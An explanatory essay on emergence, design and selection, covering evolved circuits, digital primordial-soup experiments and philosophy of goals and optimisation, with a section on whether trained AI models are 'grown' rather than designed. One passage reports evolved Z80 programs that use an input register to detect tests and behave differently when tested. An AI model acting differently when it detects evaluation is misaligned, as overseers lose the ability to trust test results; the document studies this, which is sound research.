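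The circuit was also sensitive to temperature, a by-product that nobody wanted and that hadn't helped any earlier circuit get a better score. It worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors at 23.5°C and at 43°C because it timed the tones by physical properties of the silicon that change with temperature. When Thompson loaded the same string onto a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and another 100 generations brought the population back to perfect performance.

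The table gives the answers for these cases and a few others.

| Outcome | Represented in advance? | Kept because of its effects? | By-product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A snowflake's six-sided symmetry | No | No | Yes, of how water molecules bond |
| The piezoelectricity of quartz | No, though watchmakers later made use of it | No | Yes, of how the atoms are arranged |
| A market price | No, traders plan only their own deals | No, though the custom of trading may have been | Yes, of many separate deals |
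| An eye's ability to form images | No | Yes, by natural selection | No |
| A hand-written calculator's addition | Yes, both the result and the method | Only in that programmers keep code that passes tests | No |
| Sorting by Hillis's programs | The result, but not the method | Yes | No |
| Telling tones apart in Thompson's circuit | The result, but not the method | Yes | No, but its sensitivity to temperature is |
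| A language model's arithmetic | Often the result, but not the method | Yes, if one counts changes to the weights that reduced the loss | Skill at unfamiliar kinds of problem may be |

The last row is the least certain. Gradient descent does not breed variants, so "kept" describes what it produces more loosely than it describes an eye. A model trained to predict text predicts what follows "12 + 5 =" better if it can add. Its ability to add is therefore not a by-product like the green of Sober's balls, even if no developer thought about arithmetic. But the method it uses to add might also solve a kind of problem that never appeared in training, and that success would have played no part in producing the method.

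### Where the structure comes from

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish knowledge-out from knowledge-in emergence by where a system's structure comes from. A snowflake is a case of knowledge-out emergence. The water molecules at its tip are the same as those in the middle, and a physicist tries to explain how identical parts can produce such a complicated whole. A trained network is a case of knowledge-in emergence. Training has adjusted each of its weights individually, so it is much less surprising that the whole is complicated.

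Krakauer and colleagues conclude that an impressive performance is weak evidence of emergence in a trained system. For example, a language model with 175 billion parameters got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so a model of that size could in principle store most of the answers. It could also have learned a general method, as the small network that added on a clock did. The score can't show which it did, and they would call the ability emergent only if researchers found a compact mechanism inside the model. They also think that the case for calling a model's abilities emergent gets weaker the more information about the world text contains. If training has in effect programmed an ability into the model, they write, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent".

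Krakauer and colleagues also observe that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because someone has designed or trained them to produce a particular behaviour. This is a fair objection to calling a language model emergent in the same way as a snowflake. However, it groups training with design, although Thompson's circuit and a hand-written program have very different histories. Whether a system has a target is also independent of whether it absorbs knowledge from its environment. Krakauer and colleagues count stock indices as knowledge-in emergence, and no one sets out to produce a particular value of a stock index.

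The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In the twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek took up the idea and complained that the old division of things into natural and artificial left no place for money, language or markets, which exist only because people act but which nobody invented as a whole. In a 1945 essay, he explained how a market responds when a source of tin dries up. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers begin to use less tin without needing to know what happened. The price summarises facts that no single person knows. Hayek called this kind of order spontaneous and admired it, but order without design can also be harmful, as in bank panics, which fit Ferguson's description equally well.

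Language models owe a good deal to human action without design. Millions of people wrote out sums, proofs and corrections to each other's mistakes, and hardly any of them meant to teach a machine arithmetic. To that extent, the text is a spontaneous order, like a market price. But people deliberately gathered that text and trained a model on it, and no one plays a comparable role in forming a market price.

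### Grown or designed?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the process that adjusts the numbers inside a model, but not what the numbers mean or how they produce the model's behaviour. A programmer can look for the faulty line in an ordinary program and correct it, but a developer whose model misbehaves can mostly only train it further and see whether the behaviour goes away. Hillis likewise didn't understand how his sorting programs worked, and Thompson could only guess what the unconnected cells did, even after he had located them.

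Developers do make many decisions with results in mind. The Allen Institute for AI chose some of its training text to improve its model's mathematics, and DeepSeek rewarded correct answers to get more of them. Choosing an objective can itself be difficult design work. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between the chip's two logic levels, so small improvements did not raise it. He then found that the population got stuck on circuits that merely connected the input to the output, because these could get a small positive score. He adjusted the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ by experiment until such circuits scored zero.

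When a programmer writes code, a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the chip that the programmer never reads. Someone who thinks training is design can also point out that nobody calls the resulting program grown, even though programmers seldom know in full how their own programs work. But people wrote the compiler to preserve the meaning of each line, so the programmer can rely on what the finished program will do. Training offers no such assurance, because it makes good scores on the training examples more likely, and many different mechanisms could achieve those scores while behaving differently elsewhere. This seems to be the real disagreement behind the slogans, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right about it.

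A trained network is partly designed. Its developers may have designed a particular ability, in the sense that they wanted it and chose data and rewards to produce it. But they did not design the method the network uses, and some of what it does may be a by-product that nobody wanted. The carpenter in Hume's example also built something whose design he had not worked out himself, but ships of that kind had already sailed for centuries.

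Calling a model "grown" doesn't by itself imply that the result is unpredictable. Farmers reliably get wheat without understanding its genes, because people have grown it many times before. Developers have less experience to go on when they train a larger model than anyone has trained before, or use a new kind of reward. But we can't infer from their ignorance of the mechanism that the model will have goals of its own, or what they would be. Selection produced the eye, for example, and an eye has no goals. Choosing the objective also doesn't guarantee the outcome developers had in mind, as Thompson's useless circuits showed on a small scale.

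### Whether design shows in the finished object

Paley believed that anyone who examined a watch closely enough could tell that it had a designer, even if they had never seen a watch before. The mathematician William Dembski tried to make this precise in *The Design Inference* (1998) and later books, which became central to the "intelligent design" movement. Dembski proposed that an object must come from an intelligent cause if it has "specified complexity". It is specified if it fits a pattern that one can describe independently of the object, and complex if chance would be very unlikely to produce it. He set a cautious threshold of one in 10¹⁵⁰, about the chance of tossing 500 heads in a row. He got this number by multiplying generous estimates of the number of particles in the universe, the number of times a particle can change state in a second, and the number of seconds available.

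One of Dembski's examples is Nicholas Caputo, a New Jersey election official who was supposed to decide by lot which party came first on the ballot. Caputo was a Democrat, and the Democrats came first 40 times out of 41. A fair draw would favour them at least that often only about once in 50 billion tries. That is far less improbable than one in 10¹⁵⁰, but most people would still suspect that Caputo cheated.

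The argument fails when selection is a possible explanation. The chance of 500 coins all landing heads in one throw is right at Dembski's threshold. But if someone leaves the heads on the table and tosses only the tails again, all 500 will show heads after about ten rounds, because partial successes are kept. Dembski estimated the chance that the parts of a bacterium's rotating tail would come together at random, but no biologist thinks it arose that way. He accepted in principle that the calculation must account for natural selection. But then one has to show that selection could not have produced an object before saying that it has specified complexity, so the concept adds nothing to the argument.

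Dembski replied that examples like the coins are rigged, because the person tossing them already knows the target. He claimed more generally that selection can only find what the scoring rule already contains. He cited theorems by David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved that all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible scoring rules. The coins and Thompson's experiment did have targets, but natural selection requires only that partial successes help, as even a patch of light-sensitive skin helps an animal notice a shadow. The theorems don't show that this kind of partial success is unlikely, because under most of the scoring rules they average over, similar objects have unrelated scores. In the physical world, a slightly better lens usually gives a slightly better image. Wolpert dismissed Dembski's use of the theorems as "written in jello".

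Even apart from selection, showing that chance is a bad explanation does not make design a good one. We also have to ask how probable the object would be if someone had designed it, which depends on what the designer wanted and could do. This is easy to judge for Caputo, because we know which party he belonged to and how ballots work. We can recognise a watch for the same kind of reason. Nobody can estimate this probability for a designer whose aims and powers are completely unknown.

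Signs that people made something don't always show that they planned it. Only agents produce garbage heaps, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks. Thompson knew exactly what he wanted his circuit to do, yet the output of the best one at generation 2,550 had a waveform that would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". If an engineer had worked out the same 1,800 bits on paper, the chip would have behaved the same way, and examining it could not have revealed the difference, because design is a fact about an object's history. Researchers can discover how a network adds by taking it apart, but to find out whether anyone meant it to add, they have to look at the training data, the objective and what the developers were trying to achieve.

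## Experiments in which order arises from simple programs

Hillis and Thompson let selection find how to do the task, but they set up their computers to score each program or circuit, choose the parents and make the copies. Paley's self-copying watch also had its copying machinery from the start. Other researchers have since left out the scoring, the built-in copying or both, to see whether selection can begin by itself.

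### A soup of random programs

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with 131,072 programs, each a tape of 64 random bytes. Their programming language, BFF, is adapted from a deliberately minimal one called Brainfuck and has ten commands. Four move two "heads" left or right along the tape, two increase or decrease the byte under the first head by 1, and two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's. The remaining two mark the start and end of a loop, which repeats until the byte under the first head is zero. The other 246 possible byte values do nothing, so a random tape contains only 2.5 commands on average.

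The experiment repeats four steps:

1. Pick two programs at random.
2. Join them end to end to make a tape of 128 bytes.
3. Run the joined tape from its first byte until it stops or has read 8,192 characters.
4. Cut it in half and return both halves to the "soup".

Commands and data share the tape, so a running program can overwrite both itself and its partner. The computer also changes a few bytes at random. Nobody scores the programs, and their total number never changes. If a program happens to copy itself over its partner, the soup then contains two copies, and each can do the same. Selection then starts without anyone having set it up, because programs that copy themselves displace those that don't.

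One replicator from these runs copies itself with a loop of three commands, which move the write head one byte left, copy a byte and move the read head one byte right. Both heads start at the first byte, so the write head wraps around to the far end of the joined tape and fills the partner from back to front. The copy is reversed, but it still matches the original because the replicator is a palindrome.

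The researchers detected takeovers by measuring how well the soup compressed, since a soup full of copies compresses much better than random bytes. Replicators took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 epochs, where an epoch is one round of pairings across the soup. To test whether the initial soup had simply contained a replicator by chance, the researchers stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found that replicators had taken over in only three. When they planted a single hand-written replicator, it took over within 128 epochs 22 per cent of the time, so a replicator present from the start would often have been detected by then. About half of the long runs still ended in a takeover when the researchers switched off random changes and fixed the pairings in advance. They concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

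Whether replicators appeared depended on the programming language. In a version of Forth, they took over nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs, but in SUBLEQ none ever appeared. SUBLEQ has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero or less. It can express any program, including a replicator, but the shortest replicator the researchers could write took 60 bytes. They invented a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, and still no replicator appeared in billions of executions. In both versions of SUBLEQ, a replicator that the researchers put in the soup themselves often took over quickly.

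### Interaction compared with chance

The controls in the 2024 study show that a soup can produce replicators without a lucky start or random changes, but not that it does so faster than chance. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *BFF* after a colleague pointed out how quickly random sampling finds replicators. Two of the five researchers, Luca Versari and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had also worked on the earlier study.

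By now they could recognise a single replicator before it spread. Their detector runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, and continues for five generations. It runs this test nine times and counts a program as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive. The researchers could then measure the average number of programs they had to test before finding the first replicator.

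| Source of the programs | Programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| The soup, with programs running in pairs | 5 million |
| Random tapes, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random tapes, with the byte frequencies a soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random tapes, half commands and half other bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |

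The value 64 helps because it makes it easier for the two heads to start 64 bytes apart, at matching places in the two programs. These figures are for a dialect of BFF whose single copy command also advances the read head, so they don't apply exactly to the 2024 runs. The researchers got very similar results in several other dialects.

The soup found a replicator about six times faster than uniform sampling, but about 53 times slower than the best random method. The best methods, however, rely on some human knowledge, such as which bytes are commands and why the number 64 is useful. Some of this information builds up in a running soup without human help, since sampling with the soup's byte frequencies reduced the search from 29 million programs to 1.7 million. But a person who knows only the list of commands can do better by tossing a coin for each byte.

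Sampling a whole new tape changes much more than an interaction does, since an interaction alters only one or two per cent of the bytes. Knierim and colleagues therefore also tried changing one byte in a hundred at a time. With uniform random changes, this took 440 million programs, nearly 90 times as many as the soup. It took 4.1 million when half of the new bytes were chosen from the commands, and just under a million when the value 64 was included too. So interaction works much better than small uniform mutations, but small mutations work at least as well when the random bytes are better chosen. That undermines the 2024 explanation, which attributed the result mostly to self-modification.

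The result also bears on a broader theory that mergers account for evolution's largest increases in complexity. Agüera y Arcas argues for this theory in Antikythera's *Origins*, a chapter of his book on intelligence. The standard example is the cell that engulfed the bacteria from which mitochondria descend. On this view, mutation can only fine-tune and diversify what already exists. Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), the abstract of a talk, applies the theory to digital life, proposing that small replicators merge into progressively bigger ones.

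Knierim and colleagues tested this by cancelling interactions that joined previously copied pieces beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, but somewhat more slowly. They appeared even when the researchers cancelled every interaction that copied anything, so that programs could change only by adding or subtracting 1. In that case, replicators had appeared in 40 per cent of runs after 50 million epochs. The limits did prevent replicators from taking over, so replicators need interaction to spread but not to arise. The experiments leave open whether mergers produce more complicated programs later, which is the more important part of the theory.

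### Copying and calculating on one tape

A BFF replicator does nothing useful except copy itself. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) also gave their programs problems to solve. They began with 524,288 (2¹⁹) tapes of 32 random bytes each and ran them as machine code on a software emulator of the Z80, a real processor. They divided the tapes among 32 "niches", each a 128 by 128 grid with its own polynomial to calculate. Eighteen of the polynomials were linear, such as 2*n*, ten were quadratic and four were cubic.

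In each epoch, every tape has a one in 64 chance of getting a new random byte. The computer then tests programs by putting a number from 0 to 15 in one of the processor's registers, running up to 512 instructions and reading the answer from another register. A program that gets three inputs right interacts with its partner, though slow programs receive a small penalty. A program that fails still interacts 30 per cent of the time. Partners are usually neighbours, but 5 per cent of the time they come from anywhere in the population. Interactions work as they do in BFF. Correct answers therefore give a program more opportunities to interact, but they don't copy it. If the program can't copy itself, others will soon overwrite it.

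Replication and problem-solving evolved together, but not smoothly. The first replicators to spread were chains of paired instructions that load two bytes and push them into the partner's memory. They have no loop, so they need all 32 bytes to copy themselves, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Replicators based on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later displaced them. An LDIR replicator can fit in four bytes, which leaves 28 for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks then rose.

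Mutations are less likely to break LDIR replicators, so these also took over in soups without tasks, but more slowly. When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, replicators evolved that copy one byte at a time in an explicit loop. These consistently replaced the early chains if there were tasks. Without tasks, the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

A few lineages evolved to behave differently during a test. The register that holds the test input always contains zero during an interaction, but 15 of the 16 possible test inputs are not zero. Some programs skipped their copying code, or stopped early, whenever the register was not zero. This made them faster in the test, where copying achieves nothing. The researchers had penalised slow programs, but they had not provided the register as a way to tell tests from interactions.

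### Why hard tasks need easier ones

The Z80 has no instruction for multiplication, so a program that calculates *n*² has to add *n* repeatedly in a loop. Cicala and colleagues counted a task as solved when at least a tenth of the programs in its niche gave the right answer for all 16 inputs. The linked niches solved linear tasks in most runs, quadratic ones in roughly 50 to 60 per cent, and each cubic one in about 4 to 7 per cent. When the researchers cut the links, no niche solved anything harder than a linear task. Populations that mixed too much, drawing half of their partners from anywhere, also did worse on the harder tasks.

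The researchers also gave each polynomial a separate population as large as all 32 niches combined. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all of them among the simplest. Giving programs partial credit for numerically close answers made no difference. A program whose answers are close to *n*³ need not contain any of the code for calculating *n*³, but a program for an easier polynomial may already contain a loop that a few mutations can adapt.

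People are not necessarily good at guessing which easier tasks will help. The researchers tried training the whole population on *n*, then *n*², then *n*³ and so on. The population did much better on quadratics and cubics when they used a sequence based on the ancestry of earlier successful programs, starting with 2*n*, *n*² + *n* and 2*n*² + *n*. One program for *n*², from a version of the experiment with built-in copying, suggests why *n*² + *n* might come before *n*². It adds up *n* one time too many, giving *n*² + *n*, then subtracts *n*.

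Lenski, Ofria and colleagues had already found a similar dependence in 2003, in a system called Avida (*The evolutionary origin of complex features*). Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program that could already copy itself. Of its 50 instructions, 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Copying errors produced variants. A program got extra processor time, and so reproduced faster, if it performed any of nine logical operations on numbers that it read in. The simplest operations doubled its time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit numbers and marks every position at which they agree. The only logical instruction in the language is NAND ("not both"), and EQU needs at least five of them in the right arrangement.

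| Operations rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and the others, minus one or two simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| Only EQU | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they produced an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million where all nine operations earned a reward. Evolving EQU depended on having enough useful steps on the way, but no particular step was essential. EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 schemes that gave no reward for one or two of the simpler operations.

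Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage in full. EQU appeared at the 111th change from the ancestor and depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. Simpler operations also used 22 of those instructions. The previous change had more than halved the program's expected rate of reproduction, but when the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared. Selection was not directed towards EQU at that moment, and only two programs ever had the harmful change without EQU.

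The researchers anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that selection can't build complicated things, but it doesn't show how often a suitable series of steps exists when nobody has arranged one. In Avida, people chose the nine operations and gave larger rewards for harder ones. Cicala and colleagues chose 32 closely related polynomial problems, though not the order in which their populations solved them.

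### How much the experimenters built in

The same complaint applies to replication, because someone had to choose the language for every experiment. The table lists what the researchers provided in each case.

| Experiment | Instructions and copying | Reward | Population | Not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFF soup, 2024 | Ten commands, two of which copy a byte | None | Any program can meet any other | A replicator or a score |
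| Random BFF tapes, 2026 | A BFF dialect with one copy command, and in some tests a choice of byte frequencies | None | None, since each program stands alone | A replicator or any interaction |
| Z80 soup, 2026 | A real chip's instructions, including one that copies a block of memory | More interactions for correct answers | 32 linked niches | A replicator, a program for any polynomial, or an order of tasks |
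| Avida, 2003 | 26 instructions and a complete hand-written replicator | More processor time for nine logical operations | One grid of 3,600 programs | A program for any of the nine operations |

A programming language can come very close to having replication built in. *From Entropy to Information* (2015) points out that if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in", replicators would be very easy to find. The Forth soup was nearly like this, since one byte was enough to copy itself to the partner's tape. The Z80 soup had less obvious help, because the researchers set the processor's stack to begin at the far end of the joined tape, so any program that pushed bytes onto the stack wrote on its partner.

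One can estimate how much a language contributes from how common replicators are among random programs. In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) tested all of the roughly 209 billion Avida programs that are eight instructions long. They found that 914 could replicate, or about one in 230 million, and that no program with seven instructions could. All 914 contained the three commands that Avida provides for setting aside memory, copying an instruction and dividing in two. In BFF, Knierim and colleagues counted about one replicator per 29 million uniformly sampled tapes. Their dialect allows a copying loop of only four bytes, and there are about four billion sequences of that length. By contrast, the shortest known replicator in the easier version of SUBLEQ is 25 bytes long, and there are more than 10⁶⁰ sequences of that length.

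That comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because many different programs may replicate. The standard hand-written replicator in Avida has 15 instructions. According to *From Entropy to Information*, 1,000 processors each testing a million random programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find a replicator if it were the only one of its length. But a random sample of a billion programs of that length contained 58 replicators. An estimate of the odds based on the one known design would have been too low by a factor of about a hundred trillion.

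*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) raises a deeper version of the objection. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-replicating pattern for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells with simple rules like the Game of Life. His pattern contained a description of itself and the machinery that reads the description and builds the copy. A program in a soup copies only the description. It never has to build the interpreter, the software that reads and carries out its commands, whereas a bacterium has to make the machinery that reads its genes.

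Cotler and colleagues also proved that the ability to run any computation doesn't guarantee replication. They built a one-dimensional automaton in which moving units can carry out any calculation, but a unit halts permanently if it meets another or enters a cell that another has marked. The units therefore can't pass information to each other, and only trivial copying is possible. Together with the failure of SUBLEQ, this shows that replicators won't appear in every sufficiently powerful system, however long one waits.

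The objection is right that these experiments don't show order arising from nothing, or from just any set of rules. The researchers hoped for replicators, and got them in languages where short ones exist. But choosing rules that allow an outcome is much less than designing the outcome. Nobody wrote the palindrome, planned for one kind of Z80 replicator to replace another, or designed a program to use its input register to recognise a test. The Z80's makers included a block-copy instruction for programmers, not to help random bytes form replicators. Of the systems in the table, only Avida started with a replicator that somebody had written, and even there nobody wrote the programs that computed EQU.

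### The distance from general intelligence

These programs are very far from being able to solve many kinds of problem. A replicator can only copy itself, and it does so in the same way whatever is on its partner's tape. Each calculating program computes one fixed polynomial, for inputs from 0 to 15, and gives only the remainder after division by 256. A pocket calculator can do more, and it isn't considered intelligent. The programs also don't improve with practice, only through mutation, overwriting and selection.

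The most impressive program that Cicala and colleagues found came from a larger experiment with 64 niches. In 32 bytes it copies itself and calculates *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n*, by repeated multiplication with a 1 added at the right moments. When the researchers changed one byte by hand, it calculated a polynomial of degree 14 instead. The program is compact, but it calculates only one fixed formula at a time. At 256 bits, it is about four million times shorter than Hillis's estimate for an intelligent machine. Longer tapes might lead further, as might more varied tasks, which Cicala and colleagues suggest trying, but nobody has yet shown how far such a system can go.

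Programs reached fewer solutions when they had to evolve their own copying, though they did so by a wider variety of routes. When Cicala and colleagues built exact copying into the system, populations solved the quadratic tasks in more than 96 per cent of runs on average, and each cubic task in 21 to 31 per cent. The programs no longer had to use part of their tape for copying, and copying never went wrong.

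A replicator also doesn't always lead to something more complicated. The 914 shortest replicators in Avida belong to two families, which differ in the instructions they use to repeat the copying. C G and colleagues evolved ten populations from each of the 914 and rewarded the same nine logical operations. Almost all the replicators got faster at reproducing, but only members of one family evolved a logical operation.

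## Looking purposive and pursuing an objective

A replicator in a soup of random programs runs a short loop that copies it over its neighbours. Nothing in the loop refers to spreading, though an observer could easily describe the replicator as trying to spread. Whether this description is literally true matters because a system that really pursues an outcome may find a new way to reach it when somebody blocks the old one.

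People talk about goals when describing three kinds of things. A bottle cap is a product of optimisation. Someone chose its shape to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself is passive. A thermostat steers. It compares the room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off, so the room warms up again after someone opens a window. A chess program searches. It represents positions that haven't occurred yet, along with what counts as winning, and compares the results of possible moves before making one. If it loses its queen, it searches for another way to win, whereas a thermostat keeps switching on a broken heater.

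A chess program is also a product of optimisation, and it steers the game towards checkmate, so one system can fit all three descriptions. People make mistakes when they infer one description from another. The AI researcher Daniel Filan gave two examples of this in criticising a simple definition, which says that a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. By that definition, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle, because the water would evaporate or spill without it. A person's liver also optimises their bank balance, because nobody can earn money without a liver. Filan thinks both conclusions are wrong. The cap is a rigid object that some other optimiser made, and the liver breaks down toxins and makes proteins, whatever effect that has on its owner's income.

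### Signals from the goal

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make purpose respectable in science by connecting it with engineering. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the gap between the current state and some other state.

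The essay calls behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, such as hitting a target. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition. People can aim a gun or fire it at random, so the goal isn't part of how the gun works. A target-seeking torpedo is different because signals from the target correct its course, a process engineers call negative feedback.

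Suppose the torpedo points 10 degrees to the right of its target, and each correction removes a fraction *k* of the error, so that the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* = 0.5, the error shrinks from 10 degrees to 5 and then 2.5. With *k* = 2.5, the torpedo overshoots by more each time, and the error goes from 10 degrees to −15 and then 22.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, have a similar problem. When they lift a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The researchers suggest that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback.

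Negative feedback describes the thermostat and the torpedo well, but it leaves out some behaviour that seems equally purposeful. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight. Rosenblueth and colleagues listed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, mentions the harder case of a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up and so can't provide any signals.

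The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a broader version of the idea. He held that a system is goal-directed if it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes, and if it compensates for disturbances, as the human body does when it keeps the blood at about 90 per cent water. But a marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from any point on the side. Nagel therefore added a condition to exclude results that follow from simple physical laws, but Okasha finds this condition somewhat obscure. Okasha argues that no version of this approach has managed to exclude the marble, identify a single goal for each process and allow for goals that are never reached.

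Other critics attacked the essay's method of studying only a thing's inputs and outputs. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, noted that the essay defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, which includes the case of a motionless object with other objects moving around it. Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, says the early critics objected mainly to this "black box" approach and said less about feedback itself.

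### What selection favoured and what guides the animal

In 1958, the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" to describe the purposive behaviour of organisms without suggesting that evolution has a plan. The biologist Ernst Mayr later defined a teleonomic process as one that an evolved program guides to an endpoint, as when a bacterium swims to where there is more oxygen. By a program he mainly meant instructions in the genes. These exist before the behaviour starts, so a future endpoint doesn't have to cause it. Nagel replied that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed too, but has no goal. Okasha adds that a genome is not much like a program, since gene activity depends so much on the genes' surroundings.

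The philosopher Larry Wright distinguished a behaviour's goal from its function. On the now-standard theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. A stag's antlers have a function but no goal, because they don't do anything. A behaviour can have both, and they can differ, as in Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light show that their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the function was to maintain their oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators. In either case, a lamp can mislead the plankton because they steer by light.

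Selection often produces this kind of mismatch. It favoured plankton that followed the light because doing so was correlated with survival in their ancestors' environment. Plankton that represented predators or their own future offspring would have done no better as long as the light was a reliable guide, and they would have needed a much more complicated nervous system. Selection keeps mechanisms because of their past effects on reproduction, but those mechanisms need not represent reproduction. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby therefore describe organisms as adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers. People, for example, still enjoy sex when they use contraception.

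Biologists often write as if animals pursued reproduction as a goal. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. This is a useful shorthand for why selection favoured the behaviour, but it may not describe anything that happens in the rat's brain. Similarly, *Portia* spiders seem to survey the ground and plan a detour to their prey, but experiments indicate that they choose each direction by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision.

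Animals can also represent outcomes. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit, but if it stops, its behaviour depends on whether it currently wants the food. Dickinson argues that rats meet this standard and a second, stricter one about understanding cause and effect. So selection can produce animals with goals, but the rat's goal in this test is food, not reproduction. People can adopt reproduction as a goal, although few try to have as many children as possible.

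### A wasp and a robot

The digger wasp *Sphex* is the most famous example of an animal executing a routine. She leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance of her burrow, goes inside, comes out and drags it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times, always with the same result. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have used the story to show that intelligent-looking behaviour can be mindless.

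Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre himself saw wasps in another colony drag the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. In 1985, Jane Brockmann published a careful test of 31 wasps, in which she moved the prey to 15 different places in turn. Twelve wasps repeated the nest visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey and four didn't finish for other reasons. Re-entering the nest may also be sensible, because prey can get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Females of a related species look after several nests at once, inspect each one and bring more or fewer caterpillars depending on what they find. A loop in one part of an animal's behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the rest of its behaviour.

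Scott Alexander, in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), describes an imaginary robot with rigid behaviour. It rolls forward, sweeps the area with a camera and fires a laser wherever the image is blue enough. An observer would probably say its goal is to rid the world of blue, but it shoots at a blue hologram every time and ignores the grey projector casting it. If someone fits a colour-inverting lens, it starts shooting at yellow things. Alexander concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Any goal belonged to its builders. Adding a module with human intelligence would not change the robot's behaviour if the module had no control over the laser.

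Wei Dai, commenting on Alexander's essay, imagined a second robot that behaves the same way for a different reason. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers worlds with less blue. Unlike the first robot, it represents an outcome and chooses actions that it predicts will bring that outcome about. It still shoots at the hologram, because its model of the world cannot represent projectors. So a system that fails in an unfamiliar situation may have no goal, or it may have a goal and a bad model of the world.

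### Hitting a small target

In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed to recognise optimisation by its results. *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from a ranking of all possible outcomes by how much the process "prefers" them. One then finds the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one:

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose someone wants all 20 switches on a panel to be on. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings. If all the switches end up on, only that setting is at least as good, so the result scores 20 bits. If one switch is off, 21 settings are at least as good, and the score falls to 15.6 bits.

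The formula gives high scores to things that nobody would call optimisers. A capped half-litre bottle takes up about a hundred-thousandth of a room of 50 cubic metres, so keeping a single water molecule in it scores nearly 17 bits, and the bottle contains more than 10²⁵ molecules. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses would also score 30 bits if someone had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore required that describing something as an optimiser make its behaviour easier to predict, even after counting the information needed to state its preferences, and that no simpler description work as well. This excludes a coin that always lands heads, because one can describe its behaviour without mentioning preferences. It also excludes the bottle cap, because "a rigid lid" is a simpler description. Filan considered the requirement less helpful with the liver, because a liver is too complicated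 to have such a short description.

The score also depends on what would have happened without the optimiser. *How to measure optimisation power* argues that Yudkowsky's "random tries" have no clear meaning. If springs push the switches on, for example, finding all 20 on is no achievement. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares several proposals and assumes a default set of probabilities, which might describe what happens if the agent does nothing. The score doesn't account for effort either, so a process that tries a trillion settings gets the same score as one that finds the right setting immediately.

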